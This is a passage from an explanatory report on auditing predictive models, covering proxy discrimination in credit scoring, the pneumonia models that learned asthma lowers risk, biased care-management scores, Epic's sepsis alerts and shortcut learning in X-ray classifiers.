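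*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) notes that shuffling can produce unrealistic cases, such as retired children, and proposes ways to keep the altered cases close to real ones. In simulations, these methods were far better than unrestricted shuffling at identifying the inputs that mattered. *TRIP* (2025) introduces a statistical test for whether unrealistic cases have distorted an importance score. In its simulations, shuffling exaggerated the importance of correlated inputs but was about right for independent ones.

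These papers are mostly about which inputs matter in the world, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model. A model's response to an impossible person, such as a retired child, is a fact about the model, but it may never affect anybody. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that wherever a perfect proxy for a protected trait exists, someone can build two models that differ only on people who cannot exist and agree on every real person, even though only one of the models responds to a change in the trait.

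The auditor should therefore start with plausible changes, such as giving an applicant the postcode of someone else with a similar income. The invented applicant who lives in one of the ten postcodes and uses a different branch is a borderline case. The training data included no one like that, so the network's output is partly extrapolation, but a real person with the same details could apply and would get the same result.

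### When use of an input is use of a proxy

The network uses postcode, but it may not be using it as a stand-in for race. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, set two conditions, which in the simplest case come down to capacity (the input predicts the protected trait) and use (changing the input changes the score). If $P$ is the suspected proxy, $Z$ the trait, $X$ a person's inputs and $P'$ the value of $P$ for another person drawn at random, a model uses a proxy when

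$$\mathrm{association}(P, Z) \geq \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\hat{Y}(X) \neq \hat{Y}(X \text{ with } P' \text{ for } P)] \geq \delta$$

The thresholds $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are for the auditor to choose.

Examples from Datta and colleagues show why both conditions matter. A bank that lends only in mostly white postcodes meets both, because its use of postcode tracks race and affects who gets a loan. A second bank lends in one mostly white and one mostly black postcode, so postcode affects its decisions but the distinction it draws is unrelated to race. A third bank favours mostly white postcodes but hides this by also approving people who have shown little interest in borrowing, so that its approvals no longer correlate with race. Comparing approval rates would miss this. Datta and colleagues detect it by searching inside the model for a calculation that meets both conditions, which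 requires access to the code.

An input's overall correlation with group membership can be low even when most people in one range of its values belong to the group. In a simulated example from Sharma (2026), *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, 91% of the people in one range belonged to the group, yet the overall correlation was only 0.02. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart but writes in a personal capacity, argues that auditors should look for such ranges, and measures how far the most revealing one raises the odds of membership. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of all applicants and 80% of those from the ten postcodes. The odds of membership are then 1:4 overall and 4:1 in the postcodes, an increase by a factor of 16. Sharma uses a threshold of 19 in one illustration, which would clear the postcodes, and 3 in another, which would flag them.

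Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not record applicants' race, so auditors often estimate it from surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that misclassifying applicants mixes the groups together, which tends to shrink the measured disparity. But the errors also vary with a neighbourhood's wealth and racial make-up, which can shrink the measured disparity further or exaggerate it. Estimating race from address also complicates tests of whether postcode is a proxy for race, because the association between the two then partly reflects the area's census figures rather than the race of the lender's applicants.

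Several harmless-looking inputs can also form a proxy together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search for such combinations in a model $\hat{Y} = \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_n X_n$. They consider every component $P = \alpha_1\beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_n X_n$ with each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and measure

$$\mathrm{Asc}(P,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,Z)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(P)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}, \qquad \mathrm{Infl}(P) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})}$$

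One model was trained to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities. The single input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73 with race, while a combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

Yeom and colleagues also looked for proxies for race in Chicago's Strategic Subject List, using a linear surrogate for its scores. No component with an influence above 0.05 had an association with race much above 0.03, which is a correlation of less than 0.2. This result adds to the flat race curve in *Distill-and-Compare*, which does not rule out a proxy because a surrogate's race curve can be flat when another input, such as postcode, already carries the effect. Yeom and colleagues checked the inputs that the model did use and found only weak proxies, though their surrogate explained only about 80% of the variance in the scores.

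### Two studies of credit data

Sonna and Grastien define a proxy by logic instead of correlation. An input is a proxy if, in some context, knowing it allows an auditor to deduce the protected trait. They trained a small neural network on a simplified version of the public German credit data, in which no single woman had borrowed to buy a car, so any single applicant buying a car could be deduced to be a man. The network classified an applicant they call Yahya as a good risk, and a set of facts sufficient to guarantee that result included that he was single and buying a car. This explanation does not include sex, but it can apply only to men. They still judge the decision fair, because comparable women get the same result under a matching explanation. The approach can explain an individual decision, but its deductions depend on the data. Single women do buy cars, and one such record would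 make it impossible to deduce "man" from these two facts.

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, used 30,000 public credit card records from Taiwan to train models in twelve configurations, all of which passed three standard fairness checks. They then tried to predict gender from the remaining inputs and reached an AUC of up to 0.65. Given a random man and a random woman, the best gender model could therefore identify which was which 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Age, marital status and credit limit were among the inputs most predictive of gender, and the credit models also relied on them.

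Navya and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the credit models discriminate through proxies. An AUC of 0.65 indicates only a modest ability to predict gender, and an input can predict gender but affect the score for unrelated reasons. They also found that age contributed differently to women's and men's scores, but this would happen in any model that uses age if the women and men differed in age. The study does show that some information about gender remains in the other inputs after gender is removed. In both studies, the researchers trained their own models on public data rather than auditing a lender's deployed model.

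### Why the input predicts

Even an input that meets both conditions may be a sound predictor. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* describes the view of some legal scholars who reserve the term proxy discrimination for inputs that predict the outcome because of their link with the protected trait. For example, an insurer might find that members of a support group for Huntington's disease have high medical costs. Membership predicts those costs only because it reveals who carries the gene. According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve has used a similar definition, under which a proxy predicts the outcome only through its association with the group.

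The auditor can test this for the ten postcodes by comparing residents with other borrowers of the same race and similar income. If the residents default no more often than the others, the model was using postcode as a proxy for race or income. If they default more often, postcode helps predict default beyond race and income, perhaps because it reflects local employment, and the lender has at least the beginnings of a defence. But the lender has repayment records only for the 500 residents it approved, not for the 300 it refused because of where they live.

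## The pneumonia models that scored asthma as lowering risk

Hospital records have a gap similar to the one in the lender's records. They show how patients fared under the treatment they received, but not how the same patients would have fared at home. Because of this gap, several models built in the 1990s scored asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia.

### Who could safely stay at home

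The models came from a University of Pittsburgh project that aimed to cut costs by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that a hospital stay cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment. The project's doctors wanted very few mistakes about the patients a model would send home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) put the acceptable limit at about one death per hundred patients whom the model classified as low risk.

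*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each record had 46 inputs, including age, asthma, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

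All these patients had been in hospital. To use their records to decide who could stay at home, the researchers had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and explained that a trial randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical.

Asthma breaks the assumption. A model trained on such records estimates $\Pr[\text{death} \mid x]$ for a patient with inputs $x$, while the admission decision depends on $\Pr[\text{death} \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{home})]$. The first quantity is an average over the treatments $t$ that doctors chose:

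$$\Pr[\text{death} \mid x] = \sum_t \Pr[t \mid x]\,\Pr[\text{death} \mid x, t]$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors send five out of six asthmatic patients to intensive care, where 5% die, and treat the other asthmatic patients on ordinary wards, where 20% die. Overall, 7.5% of the asthmatic patients die, compared with 10.9% of all patients. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 7.5% risk is accurate as long as doctors keep treating them this way, but not if the hospital uses the model to send them home.

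### A rule from a different model

One of the project's methods learned rules from the records. A typical rule predicted low risk for a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. Another predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the inputs but do not print this rule. The account of it comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project.

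The asthma rule came from a program that learned from records of which patients died and which survived. The project also had a neural network, but the rule program never used the network's outputs. The rule is therefore evidence of kind (b), a readable model trained on the same data, and not a surrogate (a).

The researchers inferred that the network had learned the pattern too. Caruana and colleagues write that it "certainly" had, while Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, is only "pretty sure". Neither account reports a test. The simplest test would have been to change asthma from "yes" to "no" in the patients' records and see whether the network's predicted risk rose, which would have given evidence of kind (c). The researchers could also have fitted a surrogate with TREPAN, which appeared in 1996.

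The 1990s network still probably learned that asthma lowered risk. The project's logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs in log-odds, learned this pattern, and it is simple enough that a flexible network with the same input would probably have found it too. But nobody knows how large the effect was in the network, or whether it applied to all asthmatic patients. Tan and colleagues later fitted additive surrogates to new networks trained on these patients, but the pneumonia curves they discuss are for blood oxygen and breathing rate. Even an asthma curve would have described their networks, not the original one.

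### Why fewer asthmatic patients died

The usual explanation is that doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment more than offset their extra risk. Caruana and colleagues present this as fact. Caruana's 2017 account is more cautious. The team's doctors, asked about the rule, thought hospitals had probably admitted most asthmatic patients immediately, possibly to intensive care. They also suggested that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. None of the 46 inputs recorded treatment or how long a patient had waited, so the models could not separate these causes.

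Studies of other diseases suggest that intensive care may not be the whole explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021) found that, after adjustment for other differences, severe sepsis patients with stable asthma had a 35% lower hazard of death within 28 days than those without asthma, although the 95% interval ran from 3% to 56%. These patients were all critically ill, so a better chance of reaching intensive care is unlikely to explain the difference. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* (2024) pooled Spanish studies of COVID-19 and found that hospitalized patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of death than those without it.

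Neither result is about ordinary pneumonia. But if part of the advantage doesn't depend on treatment, some of it might persist at home. The sepsis study also found that the odds of dying in intensive care were about four times as high for patients having an acute asthma attack, again with a wide interval. A yes-or-no asthma input, like the one in the pneumonia records, groups these patients with those whose asthma is stable.

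### How far ahead the network was

Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not. On one dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the 14,199 inpatients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

The larger gap comes from the 2005 paper, which used 2,287 other patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Its models predicted a "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. AUC varied with the number of patients used for training:

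| Model | 400 patients | 800 | 1,200 | 1,601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |
| Learned rules | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |

The regression got worse when it had the most data, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that the way it selected its inputs was the cause. The final rule set had only 35 rules, yet its AUC was not significantly different from the network's. The gap of 0.09 therefore mostly reflects a problem with one regression, and is a poor measure of how much performance a hospital gives up by requiring a readable model.

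Neither the 35 rules nor the final regression in that study used asthma as an input, so the asthma rule probably came from the inpatient records. The choice of outcome may also have helped, because a condition that sends people to intensive care is less likely to look protective when some of those admissions count as bad outcomes.

The 1997 comparison used a different measure, the death rate among patients whom a model predicted would survive. All eight models were within one percentage point of each other on this measure. Cooper and colleagues calculated that establishing a difference from logistic regression would require a study of at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million for some models. The network may have been the best model, but its advantage on these patients was small.

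### The decision to use logistic regression

The team decided that the network was too risky to use on patients and never deployed it. The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma pattern, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The 1997 network had about 600 weights, and its developers acknowledged that it was hard to inspect what it had learned or to add medical knowledge to it.

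The project went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, even where they were less accurate. The regression had the same fault, but its negative weight for asthma was visible, so the team could change it to zero or a positive number. Caruana and colleagues call this an easy correction but do not report whether the team made the change or what value it chose.

Accuracy tests would not have shown whether the network was safe. In the 2005 study, the best network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, of whom five (1.8%) had one. Of the network's 394 patients, 132 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home, so the comparison doesn't show that the network could admit far fewer people and still do slightly better than the doctors. If hospital treatment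 protected some of those 132 patients, it also made the network's predictions for them look correct.

### What the 2015 model added

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the 14,199 inpatients, using the same training and test split. The model had a term for each of the 46 inputs and for ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so the readable model was also the most accurate one they tested.

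The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk of death. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more care, and they recommend investigating before anyone removes the terms. Caruana's 2017 account instead lists chest pain and heart disease, and adds that the old rule program had learned no rules about them.

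The rule program missed these patterns even though its rule sets for these patients contained between 90 and 427 rules and used an average of 41 of the 46 inputs. Chest pain and lung disease may well have appeared in some rules alongside other conditions, which would have made their overall effect hard to work out. The program also accepted a new rule only if it covered at least one patient whom the earlier rules had missed, so a real pattern could end up without a rule of its own. An additive model has a term for every input, which makes such a pattern much harder to overlook. The absence of a suspicious rule, even from a long list, therefore gives an auditor only weak evidence that the pattern is absent.

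The new terms are not necessarily faults, though. The 1997 list of inputs has "pleuritic chest pain" where the 2015 list has "history of chest pain". Pleuritic pain, a sharp pain on breathing, can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If the records describe pleuritic pain, the idea that these patients were already under a doctor's care is less convincing, and the chest pain term may be a sound predictor.

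Another term may reflect a doctor's suspicion, as a blood-test order can. The model assigned lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was recorded as zero. Caruana and colleagues inferred that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. But the database used zero for both missing and normal results, so the lower risk could instead reflect healthy kidneys. The same coding explains an odd curve for heart rate, which was recorded as zero for 91% of patients and never as a value between 40 and 120, the range that includes most people's heart rates.

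### Changing the asthma term

Because the additive model sums its terms, an expert can change the one for asthma and leave the others alone. Suppose the term is −0.4, an invented value, and that a patient's other terms add up to the average risk of 10.86%, or −2.105 in log-odds. The table shows three choices:

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4, as learned | −2.505 | 7.5% |
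| 0, term removed | −2.105 | 10.9% |
| +0.72, set by an expert | −1.385 | 20% |

If the asthma term is set to zero, the model treats the patient as average in this respect, which may still understate the risk. In the invented hospital described earlier, 20% of asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care died, and a model would need a term of +0.72 to predict that. The real records could not supply such a term because they did not include patients treated at home, so it would have to come from doctors' judgement or other data.

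The edit might not change the decision for this average patient, since a risk of 7.5% is already high enough to justify admission. It matters more for patients with mild pneumonia. If a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 1%, a patient whose predicted risk drops from 1.2% to 0.8% because of the asthma term goes home. Setting the term to zero keeps that patient in hospital.

The edited model can still respond to asthma through other inputs. One of its 46 inputs is the number of diseases a patient has, which includes asthma. If an asthmatic patient also has chronic lung disease, the model still lowers their predicted risk because of that disease. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma input before training would not solve the problem either. He prefers to keep such inputs in the model, where people can see and edit their effects.

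Whether the asthma term needs editing depends on the model's purpose. Caruana gives the example of an insurer predicting how many patients will survive so that it can set aside money for their care. Those patients will continue to receive the treatment reflected in the records, so the insurer should leave the term as the model learned it.

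## Clinical models in use: care-management scores, sepsis alerts and image readers

The pneumonia network was never used in patient care, but American hospitals have used other models with comparable faults, and researchers have found shortcuts in networks that read X-rays. In the cases below, researchers mostly compared scores with what happened to patients, and sometimes edited an image to see whether the output changed. None of the faults was found by fitting a surrogate model.

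### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Health systems have used predicted costs to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial score. The data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at an academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review also cites industry estimates that health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

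At the same score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic referral to the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The fault arose because the vendor had trained the model to predict health care costs. Health systems spend less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, who have better access to care. In an invented example, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a black patient, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted annual cost of at least $8,000. A white patient then qualifies with four conditions, while a black patient needs six.

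Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault through evidence of kind (e), by comparing the scores with a second outcome, the patients' health. Checking the model against its own target would have missed the fault because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out, the cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups. The *Distill-and-Compare* method would also have missed it if the auditor had fitted the outcome model to costs, since the two sets of curves would have agreed.

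Developers can repair such a model by keeping its inputs and changing what it predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total costs, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The paper's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in black patients' share of those receiving extra help, comes from a calculation that swaps healthier white patients for sicker black patients until those at the cutoff are equally sick. That calculation uses patients' actual health, which a new model could only predict, so 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

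The vendor repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same disparity. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among black patients at equal scores by 84%. This was an experiment, so it does not show what later versions of the software predict or whether existing customers received a corrected version.

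The new target may also be biased. A chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. The 2025 study tested a method called AEquity on the same three targets and reported that 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased one.

### The first Epic sepsis model

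Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want software that warns of it. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting. It was a black box only because Epic kept it secret, since anyone with the weights could have read it.

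Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in 660 of the 843 stays, so an alert might have helped in only the other 183. Doctors and nurses see alerts one patient at a time, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, so they could not easily have noticed how poorly the model performed.

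Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases and cannot improve the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and its training does little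 to help it find the cases they miss.

### Predictions made after doctors had acted

The model's inputs also included antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore examined how well the model did before treatment began. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to gauge how severe sepsis is. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

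The researchers then calculated the model's performance with three different cutoffs:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row overstates the model's performance because it includes scores calculated after patients already had sepsis. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same rate as among all patients, so a hospital could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

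Part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from the earlier cutoff, which gives any model less data. Patients' records contained a median of 22 orders when staff first ordered one of the tests or treatments, compared with 79 when the patients met the sepsis criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 loss likewise comes from the difficulty of detecting sepsis early, only about 0.06 reflects its dependence on orders. This is a crude estimate, since the two models also differed in other ways.

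The timing of individual orders fits the same explanation. The AUC was 0.53 with a cutoff at the first blood culture, which doctors often order when they strongly suspect sepsis. It was 0.61 with a cutoff at the first fluid order, but this cutoff removed far fewer predictions because only 29% of sepsis patients had such an order.

All this is evidence of kind (e), supported by what is known about the inputs. Kamran and colleagues suggested that the antibiotics input was part of the cause but did not test this. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) likewise quotes the team as saying "we suspect". Epic could have settled this by deleting the antibiotic order from some records and recalculating the scores, or by reading the model's weights. Whatever the reason, the alerts were of little use before treatment began.

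### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), based on company documents, reported that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders. The new version consists of many small decision trees, so it would be harder to read than the old regression even if Epic published it.

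The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. These studies usually counted an infection as suspected when a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. The model's target therefore still depends on what doctors do, and a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is labeled as not having had it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They calculated the AUC up to the onset of sepsis, and again up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

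| Health system | AUC before onset | AUC before the first order | Alert threshold | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

Counting only predictions made before the first order now lowers the AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03, which is good evidence that the new version depends much less on those orders. Michigan's AUCs before treatment, 0.47 in the earlier study and 0.80 in the new one, are not directly comparable. The earlier study used a different definition of sepsis and covered only admitted patients, while the new study included emergency visits, many of them by people who soon went home and were easy to rank as low risk. Running both versions on the same patients gives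 a fairer comparison. The old version's AUC before onset ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version did better at every site, both before onset and before the first order.

The results may still somewhat overstate the model's performance. Staff could see the new alerts, which might have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that define sepsis, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the model was introduced. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

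Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the first problem by hiding the scores from staff. They trained the second version on local data at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, and tested it on 198,494 visits. Its AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. Currey and Tarabichi (2025) had earlier found AUCs of 0.90 for the second version and 0.77 for the first in an emergency department.

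Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of predictions made before treatment. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only predictions before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those before the first lactate order. They still concluded that performance had not degraded significantly. A second measure, which summarises the share of flagged patients who have sepsis across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the lactate cutoff. The cutoff may therefore have changed which patients were in the comparison, perhaps by removing many low-risk patients who never had a lactate test. If so, the fall to 0.75 overstates how much the model depends on doctors' decisions. Some dependence is still possible, because the inputs include medicines given and procedures.

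The overall AUC of 0.89 is also partly due to easy cases. In about 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning would be most useful, the AUC was 0.75.

### False alarms and late warnings

A sepsis model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms because sepsis is rare. In the Michigan data, about 41 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the new model flagged about 25 of them and about 163 (17%) of the 959 patients without sepsis. So only about 25 of the 188 flagged patients (13%) had sepsis.

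Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that the usual way of calculating the AUC makes sepsis models look better than they are. The model they studied produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies keep only each patient's highest score. With this method, they found an AUC of 0.86 at three Boston-area hospitals. When they instead judged the predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

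Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, a common remedy, lowered the AUC to 0.53 in a simulation, because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

This study's hourly result may be so low because the hospitals had not trained the model on their own data, and because the researchers calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission, so the fact that most sepsis appears early could not raise the model's score. Wong, Currey and colleagues judged individual predictions differently, over a 12-hour horizon, and found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85.

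Even a correct alert may come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues measured a median warning of 3.4 hours before onset. The two studies involved different patients, and clinicians may act sooner when reading a case than on a busy ward, but the comparison suggests that many alerts would reach a doctor who was already worried. However, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that when the model correctly flagged a patient before staff had ordered anything, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the site.

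Neither of these measures shows whether patients do better. The main favourable evidence concerns the first version. Dutta and colleagues report that Cull and colleagues (2023) found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on it. That study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so the lower odds may only reflect the hospital recording milder cases as sepsis.

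By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the redesigned second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The best-known shortcuts in medical imaging come from research models that no hospital used. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital greatly helped a network predict pneumonia.

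The size of that help is easy to calculate. In the combined data, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without it did. A rule that answers "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai image has an AUC of

$$\frac{1 + 0.92 - 0.20}{2} = 0.86$$

without looking at a single lung. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.82 on images from Indiana University, where recognising the hospital gave it no advantage.

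Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was almost always right. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. This shows that the images reveal the hospital, but it doesn't show that the pneumonia network used that information. Better evidence that networks use it came from training sets in which the researchers deliberately made the two hospitals' pneumonia rates very different. Networks trained on these sets did better on images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

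DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, obtained more direct evidence. Like many developers of COVID-19 detectors early in the pandemic, they trained networks on X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different collections. The networks did very well on new images from those collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers used a second network to redraw X-rays to look more or less like COVID-19 cases. This network changed the lungs, but also the text and markers near the edges of the images. When the researchers moved markers from one image to another, the detectors' scores changed, which is evidence of kind (c).

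In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers, some publicly available, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They asked dermatologists to examine redrawn pictures of skin, because deciding which changes make medical sense requires expert judgement. The dermatologists found that the classifiers responded to patterns of pigment that doctors also use, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the picture's colour balance, which depends partly on the camera and the lighting. A redrawn picture usually differs from the original in several ways at once, so an auditor who wants to know how much colour balance matters still has to change only that.

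## Lending models: what audits of Upstart, Earnest and others found

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's Regulation B require American lenders to tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, and Regulation B does not accept a low score as a sufficient reason. A lender using a points-based scorecard can look up which answers lost the applicant the most points, but one using a neural network has to find the reasons another way, for example by taking them from a readable surrogate model fitted to the network. Lenders therefore have a legal motive for extracting decision logic even if they never look for shortcuts.

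The reason a lender gives an applicant can be accurate and still describe a proxy. A lender may correctly tell an applicant in a letter that her college counted against her, but this doesn't show whether the lender could legally consider it. That depends on discrimination law, part of which changed in 2026.

### American fair-lending rules in late 2026

The rule that removed the "effects test" for disparate impact took effect on 21 July 2026 but did not change the duty to give reasons. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects that led the Supreme Court to recognise disparate impact in employment and housing law. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional reports instead. Opponents reply that the Act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be pointless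 if every violation were intentional. One federal appeals court has held that the Act covers disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

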